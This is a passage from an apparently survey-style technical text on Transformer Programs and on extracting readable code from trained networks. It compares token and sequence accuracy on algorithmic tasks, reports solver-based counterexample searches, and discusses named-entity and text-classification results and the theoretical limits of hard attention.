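| $s$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Program's output** | −0.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
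| **Correct answer** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If every input is 0, 1 or 2, then $s$ never exceeds 4 and the program is always right after rounding. But the program uses a curve that passes close to the correct values at those five points instead of computing a remainder, so it is wrong at $s = 5$.

### Results against MIPS

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 24 tasks with whole-number answers, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, and rounded each output to the nearest integer before scoring it. Twenty of the extracted programs were perfect, and the table shows the other four. Its last two columns give the root-mean-square error of the program and of the networks in training.

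| Task | MIPS | Accuracy of Discrete Transformer's program | Error of program | Error of networks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a binary number by 3 (`div_3`) | failed | 0.67 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Motion in a magnetic field (`magnetic`) | failed | 0.02 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Balanced brackets | failed | 0.98 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Add two binary numbers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.149 | 0.158 |

The programs are about as wrong as the networks, so the networks failed to learn these tasks properly in training, and extraction carried their errors over into the code. The recurrent networks used with MIPS, by contrast, had learned division by 3 and motion in a magnetic field perfectly, but MIPS could not extract a correct program from them.

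Division by 3 is probably hard for the Discrete Transformer because each step of long division needs the current remainder, which the last digit of the answer doesn't reveal. For tasks that depend on the whole sequence so far, the network receives all ten inputs, followed by the answers up to that point. In a running total, the last of those answers contains everything it needs from earlier steps.

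This layout also ties each program to a fixed input length. The running-total program adds the previous answer to the number nine places back, which is the right input only if there are ten inputs. For the same task, MIPS writes a loop whose update rule works for sequences of any length.

Zhang and colleagues credit MIPS with perfect programs on 21 of the 24 tasks. That count makes the two methods look about equal, but it includes two tasks that are not among the 62 Michaud and colleagues published: finding the larger and the smaller of the last two numbers. The closest published tasks are finding the maximum and minimum of all numbers so far, and MIPS failed on both.

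The Discrete Transformer has a clearer advantage on five tasks with continuous values. MIPS cannot handle these tasks because MIPS needs integer or bit labels. The errors range from 0.0000004 for an exponential moving average to 0.009 for the height of a falling object. Since these answers are not whole numbers, rounding cannot turn a close output into an exact one.

Fitted programs are also short. For the motion of a spring, a small network gives a 28-line program. A four-layer network, which is larger than necessary, gives 96 lines because several components learn to do the same thing. A mild penalty on the output weights cuts this to 34 lines and keeps the error at about 0.0001.

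### Steering the algorithm

Zhang and colleagues could also change which algorithm the network learned by removing parts of it. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally subtracts the previous number from the current one, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds the previous number back. With all the feed-forward units removed, it could no longer do this and instead learned to attend to the larger number and copy it.

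In the spring task, the network usually computes each position $y_t$ from the two previous positions and the current input:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

Zhang and colleagues then hid the two previous positions. The network found another rule, which one can derive by applying the first rule to $y_{t-1}$ and substituting:

$$y_t = (y_{t-2} - y_{t-3} + x_{t-1}) - y_{t-2} + x_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - y_{t-3}$$

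This could be useful to a scientist who wants a law in a particular form. It also shows that an extracted program describes one trained network and that the same data can lead to quite different programs.

### What can be proved about the network

Michaud and colleagues also translated the Python code for their binary adder into Dafny, a language with built-in support for proofs, and proved that the code adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly. The proof applies to the recurrent network only if the network and the code agree on all of those inputs, which tests on samples can support but not guarantee.

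With an exact translation, such a proof would also hold for the hard model on every input in $D$, as long as the code keeps the classifier's weights at full precision. An exact program makes the same mistakes as the network, so a programmer can trace the network's mistakes in a debugger. A mistake in a fitted program may come from the fit, and the fit may also have removed some of the network's own mistakes.

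The difference matters when the network stays in use, or when the aim is to find out how the network works. It matters little to someone who only wants a working program, because they can replace the network with the code and then test the code or prove it correct.

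## What counts as solving an algorithmic task

A program that exactly translates a trained network repeats the network's mistakes, so it solves a task only if the network does. How often trained networks solve a task depends on what counts as a correct answer.

Most papers report token accuracy, the share of single output symbols that are right. If test example $e$ has $n_e$ symbols to score, with correct values $y_{e,i}$ and predictions $\hat y_{e,i}$, this is

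$$\text{token accuracy} = \frac{\sum_e \sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_{e,i} = y_{e,i}]}{\sum_e n_e}$$

Sequence accuracy is the share of complete answers that are right throughout. One wrong symbol makes the whole example count as zero:

$$\text{sequence accuracy} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \prod_{i=1}^{n_e} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_{e,i} = y_{e,i}]$$

Both are usually estimates from a sample of test inputs. A stricter standard is correctness on a bounded domain $D$, such as all strings of up to seven symbols from an alphabet of six. If $f(w)$ is the right answer for input $w$, the program $P$ has to satisfy

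$$P(w) = f(w) \quad \text{for every } w \in D$$

A program that meets this standard may still fail on longer strings.

The same token accuracy can correspond to quite different sequence accuracies. Suppose a program has to label each of the 15 brackets in a string, and 99% of its labels across all strings are correct. If no string has more than one wrong label, only 85% of the strings are entirely correct. If the wrong labels are concentrated in as few strings as possible, 99% of the strings are entirely correct.

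### The tasks

Seven of the tasks come from the paper that introduced RASP. Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues repeated the original experiments in *Learning Transformer Programs even better* (2024) and included two new tasks, both forms of addition.

| Task | Required output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The string backwards | abbc → cbba |
| Histogram | For each symbol, how often it occurs | abbc → 1221 |
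| Double histogram | For each symbol, how many distinct symbols occur equally often | abbc → 2112 |
| Sorting | The symbols in order | cbab → abbc |
| Frequency ranking | Each distinct symbol once, most frequent first, with ties in order of first appearance | abbc → bac |
| Dyck-1 | For each position, whether the brackets so far are balanced (T), could still become balanced (P) or are already wrong (F) |()) → PTPTF |
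| Dyck-2 | The same with two kinds of bracket | ({})(} → PPPTPF |
| Addition | The sum of two numbers of one or two digits | 19+22 → 41 |
| Addition with hints | The same, with a letter before each digit | a9+a9b9 → a1b0c8 |

The letters in the last task are meant to help the network line up the digits. In the example from Oosterlaar and colleagues, they mark place value, so the units digits of both numbers have the same letter. Lee and colleagues assigned letters from the left instead, so the units digits in 9 + 99 get the letters a and b. This makes the letters less useful when the numbers have different lengths.

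### Token accuracy since 2023

Friedman and colleagues sampled 20,000 inputs for each RASP task, trained on 16,000 of them and tested the final program on 2,000. Their best programs exceeded 99% token accuracy on five of the seven tasks. Accuracy was 98.40% on the double histogram task and 75.69% on frequency ranking. Standard transformers did better on most tasks but not on the two histogram tasks, possibly because Transformer Programs have counting built in.

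In networks with only categorical variables, accuracy fell on the histogram, the double histogram (to 55.89%) and frequency ranking (to 64.13%). Accuracy hardly changed on the other tasks and stayed above 99% on the two bracket tasks, although a person would most naturally solve those by counting unmatched brackets.

Oosterlaar and colleagues first trained networks the same size as the best 2023 networks, then searched a wider range, with up to four layers, 16 attention heads and eight feed-forward units per layer. In 2025, Lai-Dang and colleagues compared their Adaptive Transformer Programs with a baseline that used the original method. The table gives all these results in percent.

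| Task | Friedman | Oosterlaar, same size | Oosterlaar, wider search | Lai-Dang, baseline | Lai-Dang, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 99.79 | 99.89 | 99.99 | 99.74 | 99.99 |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 99.99 | 100.00 | 99.94 | 99.95 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 99.67 | 99.99 | 66.78 | 91.81 |
| Sorting | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.98 | 99.86 |
| Frequency ranking | 75.69 | 82.39 | 83.14 | 76.44 | 80.80 |
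| Dyck-1 | 99.30 | 99.65 | 99.94 | 99.69 | 99.93 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.09 | 99.22 | 99.64 | 97.98 | 98.14 |

The wider search helped a little, mostly through more heads and feed-forward units. Sorting needed only one layer to reach 100%, whereas the best sorting network from 2023 had three.

The adaptive method's largest gain is on the double histogram, where it scores 25 percentage points above its baseline. But that baseline score is more than 30 points below the one Friedman and colleagues published for the baseline method, so the adaptive method also scores below the published result.

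*Reproduction Blog*, by Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues, also reports a low score on this task. Their networks, trained with the published sizes, got 64.11%, though their scores for reversal, the histogram and sorting were close to the originals. The score stayed between 63% and 68% for datasets of 5,000 to 100,000 examples, so the baseline's smaller training set (10,000 examples instead of 16,000) probably doesn't explain its low score. Results on this task depend heavily on the random initialization, and a team that keeps the best of several runs may report a much higher score than one that trains a single network.

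On frequency ranking, the adaptive method improved on its baseline by about four points, to 80.80%. The original method scored higher than that in both reproductions, with 82.39% for Oosterlaar and 82.07% for Sochirca. The 2026 reimplementation by Lee and colleagues also did worse than the original method. These teams did not all use the same networks and data, so small differences mean little, and the evidence that the adaptive method is better on this task is weak.

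Lai-Dang and colleagues also tested attention based only on score functions, without predicates. It reached 79.68% on the double histogram and 74.15% on frequency ranking. So in their measurements, combining the two kinds of attention works better on these tasks than using either one alone.

Sochirca and colleagues tried one-layer networks on two new tasks. The networks reached 100% on moving every symbol one place to the left, with the first symbol going to the end. They reached only 79% on run-length encoding, which turns "aaabcc" into "a3b1c2".

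### How many complete answers are right

Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 networks to find out what such scores leave out. They covered all nine tasks, with 48 network sizes per task and five random starts per size. They estimate training took 260 to 415 GPU hours.

Before training, they fixed two errors in the code that generated the addition problems. The code had treated each whole answer as a single token and allowed only one digit in the second number. Their addition scores are therefore not comparable with those from 2024.

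These are the results for the best networks they selected, all measured after annealing, since soft scores can be misleading:

| Task | Sequence accuracy | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2.73% | 75.12% |
| Frequency ranking | 16.45% | 82.89% |
| Addition with hints | 39.66% | 91.52% |
| Dyck-2 | 95.75% | 99.35% |
| Double histogram | 97.45% | 98.41% |
| Dyck-1 | 98.60% | 99.89% |
| Reversal | 99.79% | 99.96% |
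| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Histogram | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The addition program gets three-quarters of its output symbols right but fewer than 3% of its sums. Much of this difference arises because filler symbols count toward the score. The network produces one output for every input position, and most answers leave some positions unused, where the correct output is a filler. For 19 + 22, the correct output is 4, 1 and three fillers. A program that gets only the fillers right scores 60% by token, and one that also gets one digit right scores 80%.

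Frequency ranking has the same kind of filler, and each symbol's place depends on how often all the others occur. An output with most of its symbols in the right places is therefore still not a correct ranking of the input.

On other tasks, comparing token accuracy with sequence accuracy shows how the errors are distributed. Every string in the bracket tasks has 15 labels. Based on the figures in the table, an average of about 1.2 labels are wrong in a failed Dyck-1 string and about 2.3 in a failed Dyck-2 string. On the double histogram, where the answers at different positions depend on the same counts, more than half the symbols are wrong in a typical failed answer. The double histogram therefore has higher sequence accuracy than Dyck-2 despite its lower token accuracy.

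The selected networks are also better than typical ones. Across the five random starts, sequence accuracy ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% on the double histogram and from 24.0% to 39.7% on addition with hints. On addition, three of the five networks got no complete answers right. On frequency ranking, the range was 6.7% to 19.1%, but the selected network scored 16.45%. Lee and colleagues chose it by token accuracy and apparently passed over a network that got more complete answers right.

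### Searching for a counterexample

The histogram and sorting programs got every test answer right, but their test sets contained only a small part of the possible inputs. Lee and colleagues therefore used Z3, a general-purpose solver, to search for inputs outside the test sets on which these programs fail. Z3 had also outperformed gradient descent on several of the TerpreT tasks, where it searched for programs that fit given examples.

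The search uses an existing verification tool, which translates the discrete network into logical constraints. The unknowns are the input symbols. The constraints define the output of each attention head, lookup table and classifier score in terms of these unknowns, and a last constraint requires the answer to be wrong. For the histogram on strings of seven symbols, numbered 0 to 5, Z3 has to determine whether

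$$\exists\, x_1,\dots,x_7 \in \{0,\dots,5\}: \quad o_i(x) \neq \sum_{j=1}^{7} \mathbb{1}[x_j = x_i] \ \text{ for some } i$$

where $o_i(x)$ is the network's output at position $i$. The sum counts how often the symbol at that position occurs, which is the right answer.

If Z3 finds a solution, Lee and colleagues run the extracted Python program on that input. They accept the counterexample only if the program's answer is wrong, because the translation into constraints might not match the code perfectly. If the answer is right, they exclude that input and search again, up to 20 times. A search that reaches this limit or runs out of time is inconclusive.

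If Z3 proves that the constraints have no solution, no input of that length violates the stated requirement, but the program may still be wrong in ways the requirement does not cover. For frequency ranking, the requirement is that the output contains each distinct symbol and that the counts never increase from one place to the next. It does not specify the order of ties, so a program could pass this check and still break ties wrongly.

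The search soon becomes slow. For one double histogram program, it took 5,923 seconds, or about 100 minutes, to rule out failures at length seven. That length includes the start token, so the search covered only 46,656 strings of six symbols. At length eight, Z3 had not finished after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the program on all 279,936 strings of that length instead and found no errors.

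Most of these tasks have so few inputs that it is possible to run every one. Sorting has 19,530 inputs, Dyck-1 has 32,768, and addition has 12,100, counting leading zeros. Dyck-2 has $4^{15}$, or about a billion, so a solver could be more useful there. The solver found a failure in one Dyck-2 program, but it reached its time limit with a six-layer network, whose known failure was found by an ordinary test.

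In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) check programs in a different language, C-RASP, a simple language that captures concepts transformers can express. They connect the problem to Lustre, a language for programs that process a stream of data step by step, so that they can use existing Lustre verification software. This software can often prove that a property holds at every step of an endless stream, so the approach might avoid the fixed length limit. They also learn C-RASP programs from examples by local search, which makes small changes to a candidate program, instead of by training a network.

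### Seven copies of the same symbol

The search found that the histogram program fails on seven copies of 4. The right answer is 7 at every position, but the program gives 6.

The program counts correctly. Its predicate pairs 4 with 4, and a numerical head adds up the seven matches. But the program can't output a 7, because the table of classifier weights has columns only for the answers 1 to 6. The training code creates one column for each answer that occurs in the training data, and no training example had 7 as an answer.

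Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs require a 7, one for each symbol. If we draw 16,000 training examples uniformly at random from all the inputs, we get none of these six about three times out of four.

Lee and colleagues checked whether this was the only problem by running another network of the same size on all 335,922 inputs. It failed on 42. Six of these were the strings of seven identical symbols, which the missing column explains. The other 36 were among the 216 strings in which some symbol occurs exactly six times. The classifier did have a column for 6, so these failures probably came from having too few examples with large counts.

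An ordinary test could easily miss this. With 2,000 test inputs drawn uniformly at random from the domain, there is about a 78% chance that none of the 42 appears, in which case the program scores 100%.

Lee and colleagues changed the training data to include more large counts by specially constructing 45% of the examples. Most of these consisted of one repeated symbol, and in the rest, one symbol filled at least half the string. They then retrained the whole network from five random starts. Each of the five networks answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

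The classifier scores of one retrained program show how it now reaches 7. It uses both the count and the sum of the counts at all matching positions, which a later numerical head computes. For seven identical symbols, this sum is $7 \times 7 = 49$.

| Contribution at the first position | Score for answer 6 | Score for answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count (7) | 8.8 | −7.0 |
| Sum of counts (49) | 102.8 | 192.6 |
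| Everything else | −57.2 | −117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

The count on its own favors the wrong answer, but the sum of counts outweighs it. The original programs already contained both operations, so retraining did not add a new way to count, but it changed the classifier's weights and other parts of the network.

### Why sorting was harder to repair

Sorting looked like a similar case. The selected program had scored 100% on its test set, but given six copies of 3 it returned 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, although the input contains no 1. Lee and colleagues trained five networks on ordinary data and ran them on all 19,530 inputs, and each network failed on between 4 and 20 of them.

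They first used the remedy that had worked for the histogram. In all five networks, it corrected the strings of six identical symbols but increased the total number of failures. They then tried smaller shares of such examples, examples modeled on the remaining failures, and a mixture of both kinds with a base of distinct ordinary inputs:

| Training data | Fewest failures | Most failures | Average |
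|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 20 | 11.0 |
| Large counts, 45% | 33 | 76 | 47.8 |
| Large counts, 30% | 16 | 579 | 229.8 |
| Large counts, 15% | 31 | 262 | 101.4 |
| Modeled on failures, 30% | 13 | 67 | 33.6 |
| Mixture, 30% | 0 | 68 | 15.0 |
| Mixture, 50% | 1 | 22 | 11.6 |

Only one of the 30 retrained networks sorts every input correctly. Its training mixture contained 30% special examples, and the same random start with 50% gave 14 failures. None of the changes lowered the average number of failures.

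Lee and colleagues suspect that the repeated special examples left less room for distinct ordinary ones. This is plausible because they normally request 20,000 training and test examples, more than the number of possible sorting inputs, so ordinary data can already cover much of the domain.

The two tasks also need different repairs. In the histogram task, a numerical head already computes the right answer, and the rest of the program only has to convert this number into a label. The sorting programs that Friedman and colleagues inspected combine many pieces of partial evidence, so a change that corrects the output for one string can easily introduce an error in another.

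### Scores after changing the training data

Lee and colleagues also changed the data or the networks for most of the other tasks. They kept the original programs for Reversal and Dyck-1 because nothing improved on them. The table shows the selected results and the shortest reported failures. Lengths exclude start and end tokens.

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
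| Histogram | 100.00% | 100.00% | None up to 7 symbols |
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% | None up to 6 symbols |
| Double histogram | 100.00% | 100.00% | None up to 7 symbols |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | With 3 symbols |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89% | 98.60% | With 15 brackets |
| Dyck-2 | 99.54% | 96.50% | With 15 brackets |
| Addition with hints | 97.84% | 84.22% | 9 + 99 |
| Addition | 94.09% | 76.30% | With two one-digit numbers |
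| Frequency ranking | 86.18% | 57.60% | With 2 symbols |

Before these changes, none of the nine selected programs was correct on its whole domain. Three now are, but the double histogram program came from one of five runs, and the other four ended below 97%. The checks also did not cover strings of eight symbols, which were in that program's training data.

Addition improved the most. Lee and colleagues controlled how often each combination of number lengths appeared in training, with pairs of two-digit numbers making up 55% of the examples. Sequence accuracy rose from 2.73% to 58.48% on plain addition and from 39.66% to 65.20% with hints. They had also increased the number of examples requested from 20,000 to 50,000 and, for plain addition, enlarged the variables, so the balance of lengths may not explain the whole improvement. The final networks have 24 heads per layer instead of 16.

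The final addition programs still make elementary mistakes. One gives 31 for 19 + 22, the answer you get without carrying the 1. The program with hints gives 107 for 9 + 99.

The gain on frequency ranking, from 16.45% to 57.60%, is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues aimed for 40% of the examples to have at least three symbols tied for the highest count, because earlier programs had often failed on ties. They also used more data and a larger network, and the new test set had more ties. The 57.60% is the soft network's score, so the extracted program may do worse. In a separate comparison, increasing only the number of ordinary examples requested, from 20,000 to 50,000, lowered average token accuracy from 81.78% to 69.16%.

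Larger networks barely improved accuracy on the bracket tasks. With six layers, the best of five runs reached 97.55% sequence accuracy on Dyck-1, below the 98.60% of a four-layer network. On Dyck-2, one six-layer run reached 96.50%, slightly above the earlier best of 95.75%, but the other four were between 81% and 92%. One of the earlier Dyck-2 programs correctly labels a string as wrong when a bracket doesn't match, then at the next position labels it as one that could still become balanced.

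## Natural-language tasks: tagging names and classifying sentences

Friedman and colleagues also trained Transformer Programs on English-language tasks, such as finding names in newspapers and recognizing hostile film reviews. Sorting and counting have exact rules that a person can write as a correct program, but no short program can do these tasks without error, so the most the researchers could hope for was a program that is usually right.

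### Finding names in news reports

In named entity recognition, a program has to find the names in a sentence and say what each one refers to. The standard test, CoNLL-2003, consists of sentences from Reuters news articles: 14,041 for training, 3,250 for choosing settings and 3,453 for testing. Every word has a tag for a person (PER), an organization (ORG), a place (LOC), another kind of name (MISC) or no name (O). B marks the first word of a name and I any later word, which makes nine tags in all:

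| Ada | Lopez | joined | Ajax | in | New | York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | B-ORG | O | B-LOC | I-LOC |

Friedman and colleagues kept only sentences that fit into 32 positions, including a start and an end symbol. They kept the 10,000 most common words, replaced all others with a single "unknown" symbol, and turned numbers such as "19.99" into "#.#". The factored embeddings started from GloVe vectors, which are lists of 300 numbers per word, precomputed from which words occur together in a large body of text, so similar words such as "France" and "Spain" were already represented as similar when training began. Each layer had one lookup table, and all attention heads were categorical. The best version had two layers of eight heads each and four variables per word.

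Precision, $P$, is the share of the names a program marks that are correct, and recall, $R$, is the share of the real names that it finds. The usual score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A tagged name counts as correct only if its type and both its ends are right, so marking only "York" in "New York" produces one false positive and one missed name. The table includes the 2025 results of Lai-Dang and colleagues, who reran the original method and compared it with their Adaptive Transformer Programs.

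| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friedman and colleagues** | | | |
| Word-by-word baseline | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |
| **Lai-Dang and colleagues** | | | |
| Standard transformer | 71.1 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| Transformer Program | 78.9 | 72.9 | 75.8 |
| Adaptive Transformer Program | 77.2 | 73.2 | 75.1 |

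The baseline gives each word the tag it had most often in the training data. The Transformer Program beats it only on recall, finding 72% of the names instead of 55%, and its precision is slightly lower. It must be using context, since a program that looked at each word alone could do little better than the baseline. Context matters most for rare words, because the program receives the same "unknown" symbol for all of them. One of its word variables groups this symbol with "Johnson" and "Morris", which makes sense for news text, where many rare words are surnames.

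The adaptive method did not improve the F1 score. Its program is slightly shorter (916 lines instead of 991), but this count mainly covers the attention rules and excludes the table that assigns 10,000 words to groups.

### How the program tells places from organizations

In a sports report, "Leeds" can be a city or a football club. To see how the program decides such cases, Friedman and colleagues looked for the variables whose classifier weights differ most between B-LOC and B-ORG. Many are word variables, which describe the word itself, and others hold its position or the output of an attention head. One such head, in the first layer, reads the previous position, like the first head of the in-context learning program, but it copies `var3`, one of the four variables for the word there, instead of the word itself.

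In "They won at Leeds", the start symbol is at position 0 and "Leeds" is at position 4. The head therefore reads "at" from position 3 and copies its group, which also contains "In" and "At". The classifier raises the score for B-LOC if the copied value is this group. The rule works even if "Leeds" is not among the 10,000 words.

This is only one piece of evidence, because the classifier adds up weights from 23 variables for each tag: four word variables, the position, sixteen heads and two lookup tables.

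The head copies the previous word's group, not its tag. The program chooses all the tags at once, so it cannot use one word's tag when choosing the next, and it can output an I-LOC with no B-LOC before it. Lai-Dang and colleagues list typical errors of their own version, including wrong boundaries in names such as "New York City" and tagging "Apple Inc." as a place.

The group also contains "Saturday" and "match". In "On Saturday Leeds lost", the head therefore makes B-LOC more likely, although Leeds is a club here. The other variables may outweigh this, but a reader can find the weakness by reading the code, before the program makes a mistake.

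### Classifying sentences

Friedman and colleagues also used four collections of short texts. TREC contains questions, which the program sorts into six types by the kind of answer they need, such as a number or a place. MR contains positive and negative film reviews, Subj contains subjective and objective sentences, and AG News contains news items on four topics. The texts have at most 64 words. As before, the vocabulary is 10,000 words and the networks start from GloVe vectors.

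To classify a sentence, the network averages its final state over all positions and passes the result to a linear classifier. A class's score is therefore the classifier's usual sum of weights, averaged over all positions. For the word variables, this amounts to counting the words in each group, regardless of order. Only the attention heads and lookup tables can add information about how the words are arranged.

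A natural comparison is therefore a method that only counts words. Friedman and colleagues used naive Bayes, which estimates from the training data how common each word is in each class, then adds up the evidence from all the words in a sentence. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Collection | Friedman, word counts | Friedman, standard transformer | Friedman, Transformer Program | Lai-Dang, standard transformer | Lai-Dang, Transformer Program | Lai-Dang, adaptive |
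|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| MR | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| Subj | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| AG News | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 90.3 | 90.0 |

On three of the four collections, the 2023 Transformer Program beats the word-count baseline by only 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points. The smallest gain, on MR, amounts to one review in a thousand. The standard transformer scores slightly below the baseline on MR and Subj. These collections can show that discrete variables preserve the information in individual words, but they hardly test whether a program can use context.

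TREC is the exception, with a gain of almost 11 points. Friedman and colleagues examined a question that begins "how many people" and later contains "world". The word variables for "world" favor a place as the answer, but the outputs of some attention heads correctly favor a number. One second-layer head uses the current word's group to choose an early position. Seven of the 16 groups lead to position 1, six to position 4, and three to positions 2 and 5. The head then copies a variable from that position. One value of this variable covers "how", "when", "year" and "date", and makes a number more likely. Many later words can therefore repeat the evidence from the start of the question, whereas a word count includes "how" only once. This probably explains part of the gain.

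The adaptive method mainly shortens the programs. It cuts the TREC program from 5,520 lines to 827 and the MR program from 3,972 to 773, while accuracy changes by less than a point. On Subj, the program is about a third shorter, but accuracy drops by 1.9 points, falling below the 2023 score for word counts.

Film reviews contain information that word counts miss, such as negation. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had AI agents write a transformer's weights directly, without training. The agents tested each version on examples and revised it. For SST-2, another dataset for classifying text as positive or negative, the best network first detects 1,515 word patterns. An attention layer then turns positive evidence into negative if a negating word came earlier. A final layer adds up the evidence.

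Mehta and colleagues call the AI agents' results respectable on three of four language tasks, including TREC and SST-2, but the agents failed at the fourth, recognizing paraphrases. Another AI session could rebuild the networks from descriptions of at most 200 words, with an average loss of about 1.4 points of accuracy on the language tasks. A readable network can contain a rule for negation, but the agent had to supply knowledge of English that a Transformer Program must learn from examples.

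### Comparison with stronger models

Lai-Dang's standard transformers score 1.3 to 5.2 points lower than Friedman's from 2023 on all five datasets. The adaptive programs beat Lai-Dang's own standard transformers on four of the five datasets, but they beat Friedman's on only two, CoNLL-2003 and MR. Whether readable programs match standard transformers therefore depends on how well the standard ones are tuned.

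Both sets of standard transformers were also weak by the standards of the time. Those from 2023 had at most three layers and 256 dimensions, and apart from the GloVe vectors they learned only from each task's training data. Pretrained models, which first learn to predict words in large amounts of ordinary text, had done much better five years earlier. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported an F1 score of 92.8 on CoNLL-2003, compared with 76.1 for the Transformer Program. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) reported 96.4% accuracy on TREC, where the Transformer Program's error rate is four times as high, and 95.0% on AG News.

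The conditions were not identical, since BERT, for example, could use the text surrounding each sentence. But the gap on CoNLL-2003 is three times the Transformer Program's lead over the small standard transformer. The experiments show that discrete rules can compete with small networks trained on the same limited data, but they don't show that such rules can replace the models people used for these tasks.

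### Language models

Pretraining might close part of this gap, but nobody appears to have published a Transformer Program trained as a language model. Among related methods, Zhang and colleagues tested the Discrete Transformer only on algorithmic and numerical tasks, and Huang and colleagues recovered programs only from small networks trained on algorithms and formal languages.

Lai-Dang and colleagues explain that their programs do not generate text because they have no mechanism for producing output of variable length, and that adding one would require changes to both the network and its training. Variable-length output looks manageable in principle. The in-context learning program already predicts a symbol from the ones before it, and one could append each prediction to the input and run the program again. Accuracy is the harder problem, because the program would have to choose among thousands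 of words instead of nine tags, and each wrong word would become part of the input for the next prediction.

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, call it an open question whether the discrete algorithms found in Transformer Programs extend to standard language modeling. They trained language models of up to 29 million parameters on school materials, with a milder restriction than Transformer Programs use. They split the residual stream into two parts, one that only attention writes to and one that only feed-forward layers write to. They also limited how much information could mix between attention heads.

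With free mixing, the loss was 2.42. Allowing heads to exchange information only through single weights raised it to 2.48, and keeping them fully separate raised it to 2.62. The increase from 2.42 to 2.62 is 8%. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this raises perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, by about 22%. All three models already had the divided stream, which raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67 in a separate comparison.

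Kerce and Fox also multiplied the attention scores by 16 after training, so that most of a head's attention fell on a single token. The loss rose by between 16% and 27%, but the models could still generate text. They take this as evidence that the models had learned discrete algorithms. However, the variables were still continuous vectors, and Kerce and Fox did not extract any code.

In larger language models, code has replaced only some parts. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 examples of what each attention head attends to and had it write Python functions that predict these patterns from the text. They then replaced heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B with these functions, starting with the heads that the code imitated best. In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on simple children's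 stories by 16% on average.

These functions are approximations, and they replace only the attention pattern. The model's original weights still determine what information each head moves and what the feed-forward layers do with it. Many of the easiest heads to imitate attend mostly to the first token and may contribute little. Hayes and colleagues found that replacing up to about a quarter of TinyLlama's heads with code had no advantage over switching them off.

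## Programs that can be written but are not learned

A person can write a Transformer Program that reverses any string up to its maximum length, but training often fails to find one. To discuss such cases, we have to separate what a network can express from what it can learn. A task with correct answers $f(w)$ is expressible on a domain $D$ if some setting $\theta$ of the network's choices and weights solves it:

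$$\exists\,\theta:\quad P_\theta(w) = f(w) \quad \text{for every } w \in D$$

Learnability is a matter of degree. If training from random start $s$ produces the setting $\hat\theta(s)$, the task is as learnable as this probability is high:

$$\Pr_s\big[\,P_{\hat\theta(s)}(w) = f(w) \ \text{ for every } w \in D\,\big]$$

Only one of the 30 sorting networks that Lee and colleagues retrained was fully correct. That one success proves that a network of that size can express a program for sorting up to six symbols, but the program is hard to learn.

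### What hard attention cannot compute

The best-known limit concerns parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proves that no transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads can do this for strings of every length.

The proof uses the fact that each head reads only one position. An adversary can set a small share of the symbols to values that attract the heads' attention, so that the heads ignore nearly all the others. For any share $C$ below 1, the adversary can leave at least $Cn$ of the $n$ symbols free, yet the output depends on at most $c$ of them, where $c$ does not grow with $n$. If $C$ is 0.9, $c$ is 50, and 1,000 symbols is long enough for the theorem to apply, then at least 900 symbols are free and at least 850 of those do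 not affect the output. Flipping any one of these changes the parity but not the network's output.

The same argument rules out checking whether brackets balance, but not checking whether a string contains only 1s, because an attention head can detect a 0 and a single 0 is enough to reject the string.

Later work described the limits in terms of known classes of problems. Hao, Angluin and Frank showed in 2022 that hard-attention transformers without masks can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that Boolean circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Parity is a classic problem outside this class. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studied a variant in which each position can read only from positions on one side of it and has no other information about order. It showed that these transformers recognize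 exactly the star-free languages, the sets of strings that can be defined with "or", "followed by" and "not", without an operator for repetition.

The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, since one can define them as the strings that do not start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The strings consisting only of an even number of a's do not form a star-free language. If the network also receives periodic position signals, it can recognize this second set, but it still cannot compute parity.

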